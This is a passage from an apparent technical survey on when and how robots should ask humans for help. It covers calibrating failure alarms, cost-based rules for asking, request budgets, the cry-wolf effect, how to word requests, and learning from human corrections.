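As the bowl example showed, the share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the policy fails. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi\cdot \text{detection rate}+(1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the robot fails. A detector that caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs would be much better than any in the table above. If 2% of runs failed, 1,000 runs would contain 20 failures and 980 successes. The detector would catch 18 of the failures and interrupt 49 of the successes, so about 27% of its alarms (18 of 67) would be real. If 30% of runs failed, it would catch 270 failures and interrupt 35 successes, and about 89% of its alarms would be real.

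Learn-then-Test bounds both rates, so Podolinsky and colleagues can put the two targets into the formula and get a guaranteed minimum. For targets of 20% and 35%, the minimum was 71%. That figure depends on how often the policy fails, and the policy they used failed in more than half of its runs. With the same targets and a policy that fails 2% of the time, the minimum would be about 3%.

A policy that rarely fails therefore needs a much stricter alarm, and setting one takes more calibration data. If 2% of runs fail and the detector catches 90% of those failures, the false-alarm rate can be at most 1.8% for half the alarms to be real. To meet that limit, the constant threshold needs at least 54 successful calibration runs. Learn-then-Test, with the settings Podolinsky and colleagues used, would need more than 320 successful runs with no false alarms. It would also need failed runs, and collecting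 100 of those takes about 5,000 runs at a 2% failure rate.

### When conditions change

New tasks break the assumption behind all of these guarantees except the refusal to certify, and can push the false alarm rate well above its target. In the LIBERO-X tests, the constant threshold set for 20% false alarms produced 19% on seen tasks and 37% on unseen ones.

The direct fix is to recalibrate in the new conditions. Xu and colleagues tried this on their towel tasks by building a separate band from successful runs in each changed scene. But someone has to collect and label those runs whenever the scene changes, and a household can't do that for every new tablecloth.

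*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare for changes by adding distractor objects to familiar scenes, rewording the instructions, and running the policy again under these conditions. It adds the new runs to both the training data and the calibration set of a *SAFE* detector. The test runs also contained other changes, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting.

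The researchers report the F1 score, averaged over thresholds from strict to sensitive. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the detection rate, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

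SAFECAST beat *SAFE* in all four settings. But with π0 on the real arm, a detector that sounded the alarm in every run would have scored much higher than either, because about 58% of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs correctly left alone. SAFECAST's score is an average that includes very strict thresholds, which lowers it, but even its most sensitive threshold reached an F1 of only 0.67.

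The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues included different lighting, table textures and further rewordings than when they used only distractors and simple paraphrases. They say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. Calibrating on a mixture of normal and altered runs gives a guarantee only for that mixture, and the mixture in a real kitchen will be different. In *VLA-Scope* (2026), software instead classifies how the scene or instruction is unfamiliar, then uses that category to compute the failure score.

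### Recalibrating during deployment

A robot at work keeps producing new runs, and Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use them to adjust the alarm. Their threshold $\tau$ moves only after successful runs, since only those can contain a false alarm:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(F-\alpha),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the run had a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a target $\alpha$ of 10%, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one successful run in ten has a false alarm. When the researchers instead updated the threshold after every run, failures included, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the detector caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

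The rule guarantees that, after $N$ successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target, with no assumption about where the runs come from. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, which is too loose to be useful with a 10% target. Because the bound applies to the whole history, the rate can still be high for a week after a month with few false alarms. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9% overall but rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The bound again covers only false alarms.

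Moving the threshold can't help if the scores no longer separate good runs from bad ones. Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings of 434 runs by four VLAs on real arms, switching the task and the policy version without notice. After the switch, a fixed detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.54, close to chance. In a second version, they refit the detector's last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded, which raised the average to 0.66. The two detectors were level for the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated one scored 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. On the original task, before any switch, updating made the detector slightly worse at ranking runs.

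The method depends on knowing how each run would have ended without help. If a person takes over whenever the alarm sounds, nobody learns which alarms were false. The only successes left to count are runs without an alarm, and each of them lowers the threshold, so the robot would ask for help more and more often. To prevent this, the robot could finish some of the flagged runs under supervision, or the person could record after each request whether help had been necessary.

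## Deciding whether a request is worth the human's time

Calibration can keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, such as 5% or 20%, but to choose the limit, an engineer has to know how much a needless request burdens the human and how much harm a missed failure causes.

Let $p$ be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, $C$ the cost of that failure, $e$ the chance that help prevents it, and $c$ the cost of asking. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pC$. Asking costs $c$ for certain, plus $(1-e)\,pC$ for the failures that help doesn't prevent. Asking is therefore cheaper when

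$$p\,e\,C > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{e\,C}.$$

Chow's rule for refusing to read a character is the special case in which help always works.

Suppose a request takes $0.50 of someone's attention, a failure means a broken bowl and a mess that together cost $20, and help prevents the failure 90% of the time. The cutoff is $0.50/(0.9\times 20)=0.028$, so the robot should ask once the chance of failure passes about 3%. At that cutoff, asking is worthwhile even though 35 requests in 36 would be needless. If the mistake would ruin a $400 microwave, the cutoff drops to 0.14%, or one run in 720. If the worst outcome is a towel that costs 30 cents to refold, the robot should never ask, because even a certain failure is cheaper than the request. The quality of the help matters as much as the stakes. A helper who sees only a blurry image and prevents one failure in five would raise the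 cutoff for the bowl to 12.5%.

A detector may not be accurate enough for a given cutoff. The one in the previous section catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If the robot fails 2% of the time, the chance of failure is 27% after an alarm and 0.2% without one. For the $20 bowl, the robot should ask after an alarm and carry on otherwise. For the microwave, even 0.2% is above the cutoff, so the robot should ask every time, which makes the detector useless for that decision. Checking that a score of 0.14% is accurate would also take thousands of runs.

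Pathak and Krishna worked out a version of the rule for a robot that has already failed and is choosing a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated human names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a vague answer 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 3.0 units and asking 4.8, so it should act. The robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 24% if a question costs 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

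Price had little effect on how often the models asked. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time at every price, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the price was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should compute the decision from measured accuracy and stated costs instead of leaving it to the model's confidence.

### Looking again, retrying or waiting

Asking and carrying on are rarely the only options. Suppose an alarm has just sounded, so the chance of failure is 27%. The robot could move its wrist camera for $0.05 worth of time and ask only if it sees a problem. Assume this second look reveals 95% of real problems and never invents one. The expected costs are then:

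| | $20 bowl | $400 microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $5.40 | $108.00 |
| Ask now | $1.04 | $11.30 |
| Look first, ask only if there is a problem | $0.96 | $15.84 |

For the bowl, the look is worth taking because it avoids most needless requests. For the microwave, the harm from the 5% of problems it misses outweighs the benefit of fewer requests. Pathak and Krishna similarly found that the best choice depended on costs. Once a question cost 6 units, reading the robot's own force sensor for half a unit became the best choice for four of the six models. The other two did not diagnose any better when the readings were added to their images.

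A robot can also retry, and many systems allow a fixed number of retries before calling someone. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested such a limit on a cheap arm that put a cube in a tray and took it out again. Under one rule, the arm kept trying as long as it could reach the cube. Under the other, it also called a person after two failures in a row.

The retry limit did not help. Attempts made straight after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as all placements (28 of 47). The limit stopped the arm three times, and the person stepped in twice as often per success, although most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. Telrandhe and Sharma then used the logs to test a rule that weighed the benefit of a reset against the time it took. If a second of human time was worth as much as a second of robot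 time, a reset was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points. The estimated gain was below zero at all ten decision points, so under this rule the arm would never have asked for help.

Thirteen retries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and some failures do repeat. In an earlier session, the same arm twice stopped a centimetre or two above the cube, from the same position, and its software would have kept retrying indefinitely. A robot should count how often retries have worked for each kind of failure, because otherwise the same retry limit would apply to a slipped grasp and a stuck arm.

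The third option is to wait for a better moment. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost of interrupting is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

$$H(g) > C_q(t)\,\log n,$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of its beliefs about what the person wants, $n$ is the number of possible goals and $C_q(t)$ is the current cost. If two bowls are equally likely, $H(g)$ equals $\log 2$, and the robot asks as soon as the cost drops below 1. If it is 90% sure of one bowl, it waits until the cost is below 0.47.

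This spaces the questions out, but entropy doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. Doubt between a red cup and a blue one counts the same as doubt between a plastic bowl and a metal one, though confusing the bowls may do more harm. Waiting also makes help less useful if the situation is getting worse, since a human who could have saved a tilting bowl can do little once it has fallen.

### Asking within a budget

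Few robot owners can put a dollar figure on every failure, but most can say how often they are willing to be interrupted. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from that limit on interruptions. Its method uses two tests to decide when to ask a person to take over the controls, both while the robot is learning and afterwards.

The novelty test measures disagreement within an ensemble of policies, as described earlier. The risk test covers familiar situations that often lead to failure, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over. A separate network estimates the robot's chance of reaching its goal from the current state, giving less weight to successes further in the future. The risk is one minus that estimate.

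The owner chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as at 1% of timesteps. The software scores each state for novelty and risk, and sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. The robot requests a takeover when either score is above its threshold. In a simulated task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of timesteps and risk at 0.79%, so two tests set to 1% each can produce requests at nearly 2% of timesteps. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed movements resemble theirs and the risk score has fallen below its median. Because this condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, control doesn't pass rapidly back and forth.

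After training on the simulated ring task, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 when a person had watched constantly during training and decided when to step in. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 trials. It succeeded in 12 of 20 without the novelty test and 18 of 20 without the risk test.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, they made 7.9 interventions on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With the next best method that let robots request help, they made 10.0 interventions and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. They also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger instead of 21, so fewer interruptions left them with more attention for the game.

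A budget limits the burden on the person but doesn't account for how much damage a mistake could do. With the same 1% budget, a robot that folds towels and a robot that carries knives would both ask for help in their riskiest 1% of moments, though the towel-folding robot should perhaps never ask and the knife-carrying robot should ask more often.

### Mistakes that the robot can't undo

Help is most valuable just before an irreversible mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, taught simulated robots to recognise irreversible states, such as when a peg has fallen off the table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find where the change happened without labelling every step. The person judges the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about ten judgements for a run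 of 1,000 steps.

In training, a robot that enters a state labelled irreversible earns less than the worst ordinary reward, so it learns to avoid such states. The labels also train a classifier to estimate the chance that the robot's current state is reversible, and the robot calls for help when that estimate falls below 50%. In two tasks with objects on a table, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one per 25,000 steps, far fewer than with earlier methods that asked for help.

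This frees a person from watching the robot practise, but the robot asks for help only after the peg has fallen. A kitchen robot needs the warning earlier, so it could apply the same kind of classifier to the predicted result of its next movement, with a cutoff much lower than a 50% chance of irreversible damage. Xie and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong when a robot has not yet encountered many irreversible states, and a household robot should rarely encounter any.

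### Estimating the cost to a particular person

The examples so far assume that every request places the same burden on the person. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much requests burden the user of a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot has six ways of picking up a piece of food with a fork, and it can also ask the person which to use. The paper treats the robot's choice as a *contextual bandit*, a learning problem in which the robot sees a situation, picks one action and learns only how well that action worked.

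For each way of using the fork, the robot estimates the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty. It then compares a pessimistic estimate for its best action with an optimistic one for the runner-up:

$$G = (\hat r_2 + u_2) - (\hat r_1 - u_1).$$

Suppose the best action scores $0.7\pm0.1$ and the runner-up $0.5\pm0.2$. The runner-up could score as high as 0.7 and the best action as low as 0.6, so the gap $G$ is $0.7-0.6=0.1$ and the runner-up might be better. The robot asks for help when $G$ exceeds the person's predicted workload multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, it would ask at a workload of 0.4 (threshold 0.08) but not at 0.6 (threshold 0.12). If two actions have equally low scores with no uncertainty, the gap is zero and the robot doesn't ask. This is sensible here because the person can only choose among the same six actions.

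To predict workload, the researchers had 106 people answer a robot's questions while they did sums, transcribed video or did nothing else. Fourteen had mobility limitations, and three were occupational therapists simulating such limitations. These 17 reported an average workload of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the others. Despite this small difference, the robot in simulation asked for help with 87% of the foods when it used a model fitted to people without limitations, but only 33% when it used a model fitted to the 17, and its average success rate fell from 0.67 to 0.34.

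In a test with a real arm and 19 people, the robot mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft and slip off the fork, and handled carrot and cantaloupe alone. Its success rate was 26% higher than when it never asked, and the participants' workload rose 47% less than when it always asked. The one participant with a severe mobility limitation, who had multiple sclerosis, reported low workload with every method. The researchers suggest that someone who asks for assistance all day may find a robot's questions a small burden. A robot using a model based on group averages would have asked this person too seldom.

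People also differ in whether they answer at all. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people do chores in a virtual office while a lost delivery robot asked them for directions. They gave accurate help 29% of the time and ignored the robot 45% of the time. The fitted model is

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h - 0.05 - 5.90\,b - 8.60\,b\rho,$$

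where $h$ is the person's general helpfulness (0 on average), $b$ is how busy they are and $\rho$ is how often the robot has asked in recent encounters. For an average person, the predicted chance of help is 49% during a break. If the robot has asked in 40% of recent encounters, the chance is 20% when the person has just enough time to help ($b=1/7$) and 4% when they barely have time for their own task ($b=1/3$). Someone one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 74% of the time in the middle case. Frequent asking does no harm during a break, because the last term is then zero.

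The robot can't observe $h$, so it updates its estimate after each yes or no. In a second study with 100 people, a robot using the full model asked for help 7.8 times on average and got it 3.8 times. A robot that considered only how busy people were and how often it had asked them asked 9.6 times and got help 3.3 times. A robot that considered only the individual asked 10.4 times and got help 3.5 times.

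In the cost rule, $e$ includes the chance of an answer. If only one request in five gets a response, the cutoff for the $20 bowl rises from 3% to about 14%. Carrying on with a metal bowl is still unsafe when everyone is busy, so the robot should stop and wait. Nanavati and colleagues are also concerned that a robot that keeps returning to whoever says yes may put most of the work on women, because people tend to expect women to be more helpful.

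### A Spot robot that learned when to call

These methods use a formula to decide when to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, November 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a robot that learned from past missions when to ask. The researchers used recordings of 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels and a person could place a waypoint to guide it out of trouble. To add variety, they simulated more interventions with a model fitted to 27 real operators, some skilled and some not.

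The policy takes in the last 100 timesteps of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and time since its last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term value of alerting the person and of carrying on, then chooses the option with the higher value. Two other outputs predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's intervention would achieve. Training the network to make these predictions forces it to learn information relevant to the decision, although the predictions themselves aren't used to decide.

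Training used *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recorded decisions and their rewards without trying new ones. Each step earned 1 point if the explored area grew and lost 1 if it didn't. An alert that led to an intervention and then to progress earned

$$1+\frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the area gained. An intervention without progress cost 1 point. If nobody responded, the alert cost 1 point when the robot got going by itself and earned 1 when it stayed stuck. The training also lowered the estimated value of choices that were rare in the recordings, since the data offered little evidence about them.

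Even the smallest gain after an intervention earned 6 points, and no term directly penalised using the person's time. An owner whose time became more valuable would therefore have to retrain the policy. Progress after an intervention also counted as the result of help, even if the robot might have made it alone. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

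Twenty people then supervised a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed rules and one with the learned policy. The fixed rules raised an alert if Spot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout, participants also had to check photos of objects the robot had detected.

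| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot sent 37% fewer alerts and explored 14% more ground than under the fixed rules, and participants reported less work. The differences in recovery time, trust and how useful people found the alerts could have been due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suspect that people put some trust in the fixed rules because they could see that the robot had stopped and so understood why an alert had sounded.

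Workload was highest without any alerts, because participants had to keep checking on Spot themselves. A well-timed request can therefore save attention as well as use it. The study tested only 20 people, most of them inexperienced, with one robot at one site, and the fixed rules were a fairly weak baseline. In simulation with novice-like users, a contextual bandit came closer to the learned policy, reaching 206 square metres compared with 217 for the learned policy and 190 for the fixed rules. More than a third of the learned policy's alerts still did not lead to both help and progress.

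### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few real problems as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the result, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most alarms are false, so operators lose trust in them and respond more slowly or not at all, even when an alarm is real.

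*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means attending to other things while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms reduced both, and that an aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. One possible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

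Other experiments give less clear results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both highly reliable and less reliable warnings. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less as false alarms increased, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a real danger.

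Experiments with robot teams suggest that reliable alarms are worth having. Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra found that operators resolved more robot failures when alarms were 90% reliable than when they were 50% reliable. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, though, operators who saw every alarm noticed failures sooner but searched no more ground and found no more victims than operators without alarms.

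*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70% to 75% reliability, below which an aid may be worse than none. Robot designers should be careful with that figure, because the person who answers a detector's alarms experiences only how often the alarms are real, not how accurate the detector is overall. The detector from the start of this section judges 95% of runs correctly, yet only 27% of its alarms are real.

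The cry-wolf effect can cost more than the interruptions. At $0.50 each, that detector's 49 false alarms per 1,000 runs cost $24.50. If those false alarms also led people to handle only half of its 18 real alarms properly, instead of 90%, an average of 7.2 more failures would get through, costing $144 at $20 each. Nobody has measured how large this drop would be for household robots, so the $144 is only illustrative.

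### Which error to prefer

Those who favour sensitive alarms argue that a failure usually costs far more than a question. With the $20 bowl, catching one more failure is worth up to 35 extra needless requests, and with the microwave about 720. Their opponents reply that nobody will answer 720 needless requests with the same care, so sending that many would make the answers less reliable. Both arguments are sound, and the balance depends on the task. False alarms are the worse error when mistakes are cheap and reversible. Where a mistake could injure someone, misses are worse, and the robot should stop by itself on weak evidence instead of depending on a person's patience.

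A household robot may fold towels, carry bowls and start a microwave in the same afternoon, so any single cutoff for asking will be wrong for most of its work. The planner usually knows which step comes next and could look up a cutoff for it. The same weak alarm could then trigger a retry when the robot is folding a towel and a question when it is about to start the microwave. The cutoff can also depend on the time of day. If waking someone at night counts as $5, the cutoff for the bowl rises from 3% to 28%, and the robot can leave the bowl until morning. Hoque and colleagues similarly suggest a smaller request budget at night, when fewer operators are available.

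The choice also depends on who pays. A company that employs remote helpers pays the full cost of each request but perhaps only part of the cost of damage in a customer's kitchen. If it pays a quarter of the $20, its own best cutoff is 11%, four times the cutoff that would be best for the company and the customer together. A fleet operator under pressure to reduce requests would be tempted to raise it further.

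## Wording the request and using the answer

Once a robot has decided to ask for help, it has to choose what to ask for. The requests below are ordered from least to most demanding for the person.

| Request | In the kitchen | Failure it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | "Shall I heat the plastic bowl?" | One likely plan, but a costly mistake if it is wrong |
| Choose from a list | "The plastic bowl or the metal one?" | An instruction with a few possible meanings |
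| Supply information | "Where are the clean bowls?" | A missing fact that the robot can't guess |
| Mark a point or path | "Please tap the place where I should grip." | The right object, but a bad grasp or a blocked route |
| Take over | "Please free the bowl from the door frame." | A movement that the policy can't make |

The easiest requests to answer work only if the robot has already worked out most of the answer. If the person answers "no" to a confirmation, the robot learns only that its one plan was wrong. A choice from a list gives it more information, provided the right answer is on the list, which is why KnowNo always adds "an option not listed here". An open question doesn't restrict the person to listed answers, but the reply may be as ambiguous as the original instruction.

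The request also has to match the failure. If a wet bowl keeps slipping out of the gripper, asking the person which bowl they want won't help, even if they answer correctly.

### Telling the helper what to do

The person who gets the request may be busy and may not have seen what happened. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem with a team of small robots that assembled an IKEA table. Before and after each step, the software compared the tracked positions of the parts with what the plan required. If they didn't match, it identified which human action would fix the problem, such as handing over a particular table leg, and searched for a sentence to describe that action.

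A simple rule would pick the sentence that best fits the desired action. This favours short sentences, because every added phrase is another chance for a poor fit. The researchers' better rule also considers what else the listener might take the sentence to mean. In simplified form, it scores a sentence $\Lambda$ by

$$h(\Lambda) = \frac{m(\Lambda, a^*)}{\sum_a m(\Lambda, a)},$$

where $m$ measures how well the sentence fits an action, $a^*$ is the desired action, and the sum covers all the actions the person could take.

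Suppose there are two white legs, and the robot needs the one on the black table. "Give me the white leg" might fit both legs at 0.9, so it scores $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the needed leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, so it scores $0.8/0.9 = 0.89$. The simple rule would choose the first sentence, while the better rule would choose the second.

In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the right response.

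| Request | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit to the action | 52% |
| Best fit, considering the listener | 64% |
| Written by a person | 94% |

The request "Help me" did no better than guessing. The template was a weak baseline because a stranger can't know which part is number 2. Most of the better rule's errors came from wording that was still ambiguous. For instance, many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

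Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task while the real robots asked them for help. With the better rule, 78% of their interventions were error-free, compared with 57% when the robots said only "Please help me". The share that solved the problem within 60 seconds rose from 70% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. People still found it hard to hand parts to a robot, even after practising. Tellex and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask them to put the part on the floor nearby instead.

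### Writing for someone who knows less

A visitor may not understand a request that is clear to the robot's owner. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this with a browser game in which one person wrote a robot's request and others tried to carry it out. Some helpers saw labels on the rooms and parts or a guide to the controls. On 321 requests that both groups tried, helpers with this information succeeded about 77% of the time, and helpers without it succeeded 60% of the time.

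The gap was widest when helpers had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak". When the request gave only the names, 89% of informed helpers succeeded but only 7% of uninformed ones did. When it also described the parts' shape or colour, the figures were 94% and 58%. The writers chose their own wording, so other differences between the requests may have contributed. But the descriptions did not seem to hinder people who already knew the names, so a robot should include descriptions when it doesn't know whether its helper is informed.

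Language models had the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 24 requests for the game, and 70 people tried to follow them. Informed helpers succeeded 74% of the time and uninformed ones 58%. Uninformed helpers did better with the models' requests than with human-written ones in all four tasks, but the results come from two separate studies, so the models' wording may not be the reason. The researchers did not test whether a model writes better requests when told who will read them.

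### Telling the helper what went wrong

A robot that can't work out the remedy, as the furniture robots could, can describe the failure and let the person find the remedy. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what such a description should contain in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. They simulated a robot that moved objects from a table to a kitchen counter and failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or out of reach.

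The analysis covered 70 people without expert knowledge. Each diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then 12 more with one of these:

- no explanation
- the failed action: "Robot could not find the object"
- the action and its cause: the object "is hidden from view"
- the action and the last step that worked: the robot had finished scanning
- the action, the cause and the last successful step

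People diagnosed failures better when the explanation included the cause than when they got no explanation or were told only which action failed. Explanations that included the cause also helped people choose a remedy, compared with no explanation. The version with all three parts worked best overall and was especially useful for internal faults that people couldn't see in the scene.

In a second study with 41 people, a small neural network wrote the explanations for a simulated office that was not in its training data. Its explanations helped people about as much as the scripted ones, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Ten versions of the network, trained on different splits of the data, averaged 82% correct explanations in the office, and the researchers used the best one for the study. A less accurate version would sometimes lead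 the helper to work on the wrong problem.

A good request can combine both approaches: "I lifted the white bowl into the microwave, but its rim is caught on the door frame. Please push it fully inside." The helper learns what worked, what failed and why, and what to do.

### When the answer is wrong, vague or missing

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. Suppose the robot asks one question per task, 5% of answers are wrong, and every wrong answer ruins the task. A promised success rate of 85% then falls to

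$$0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81.$$

With three questions per task, the success rate falls to $0.85 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.73$. To still achieve 85%, the robot would have to aim for $0.85/0.95^3 \approx 0.99$, which would mean longer lists of options and even more questions. These errors matter more when the robot is otherwise more reliable. With a promised success rate of 99%, one question per task raises the failure rate from 1% to 6%.

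The robot's sensors can catch some of these errors. Tellex and colleagues' robots resumed work only when the tracked positions showed that the person had fixed the problem. In the kitchen, if someone says the bowl is in the microwave, the robot should check with its camera before closing the door. Sensors can't check a preference, but the robot can check whether the chosen object is there and safe to use. If the answer is "the metal one", the robot should point out the danger and refuse to start the microwave.

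Asking the same person again in the same words can catch a slip, such as a tap on the wrong button, but catching a misunderstanding requires different words. Asking a second person can help if the two people make mistakes independently. If each were wrong 5% of the time on a question with two options, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. They would disagree 9.5% of the time, and the robot would then need a third answer or another way to decide.

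If the wording of a request caused one person's mistake, a second person will probably make it too. When Ekpo and colleagues' requests gave only the part names, nearly all the uninformed helpers failed, so asking another would have achieved little. The robot should instead reword the question or ask someone who knows more. Tellex and colleagues suggest sending some requests to untrained users and others to technical support. Trained staff also make mistakes, and some robotaxis have acted on wrong answers from remote staff.

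A vague answer can still narrow the choice. If there are two white bowls and a blue one, and the person says "the white one", the robot can rule out the blue bowl and ask about the other two.

Some requests get no useful response. For 26 of their 102 requests, the furniture robots waited 60 seconds and then moved on to another part of the assembly. A robot should never treat silence as a yes. It can move on if it has other work to do, and otherwise it should wait.

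### Turning corrections into training data

A correction can also prevent the next failure if the policy learns from it. When a policy is trained only on successful demonstrations, its training data contains few mistakes. A small error can take it into a situation that no demonstrator reached, where it is likely to make a larger error.

*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training loop that addresses this. The robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it gets into, and engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to start a correction. *Human-gated* methods such as HG-DAgger rely on a person to watch and decide when to step in, while *robot-gated* methods such as ThriftyDAgger have the robot ask for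 help.

Human-gated correction is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot whose operator takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state. The operator returns it to a state from which it can continue, and the correction is added to the training data for the next round.

These methods copy the expert's actions but, as *SimPT* (2026) points out, don't directly use the success or failure of the robot's own attempts. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5, uses both the expert's actions and the results of the robot's attempts. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used RECAP to train a VLA of the same name to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

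RECAP first trains a separate network to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. The value $V$ is the negative of that number. The *advantage* of a stretch of $N$ steps measures whether it brought success closer than expected:

$$A_t = -N + V_{t+N} - V_t.$$

Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain. If it estimates 80 after the next 10 steps, the advantage is $-10-80+100=10$, so the robot is 10 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot fumbles the bowl and the estimate rises to 120, the advantage is $-30$. During training, each action comes with a label that marks its advantage as positive or negative, depending on a threshold for the task. At run time the policy always receives the positive label, so it favours the kind of actions that went well.

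RECAP labels every human correction as positive, which is justified only if the corrections are good. Amin and colleagues caution that takeovers disrupt the run, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed.

Each of the two rounds of data collection for box assembly included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with human interventions. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit about 90% of the time. These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. The robot also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without corrections, succeeding more than 90% of the time after one round of 300 attempts.

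The takeover can put bad examples into the data. If the operator's hand is in a different position from the robot's, the robot may jump to match it. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that first aligns the two poses, then blends the hand commands over two seconds. *ROVE* (2026) treats interventions as data of mixed quality and learns which parts are useful. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) reduces the need for human corrections by having coding agents produce corrective demonstrations.

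### What corrections leave out

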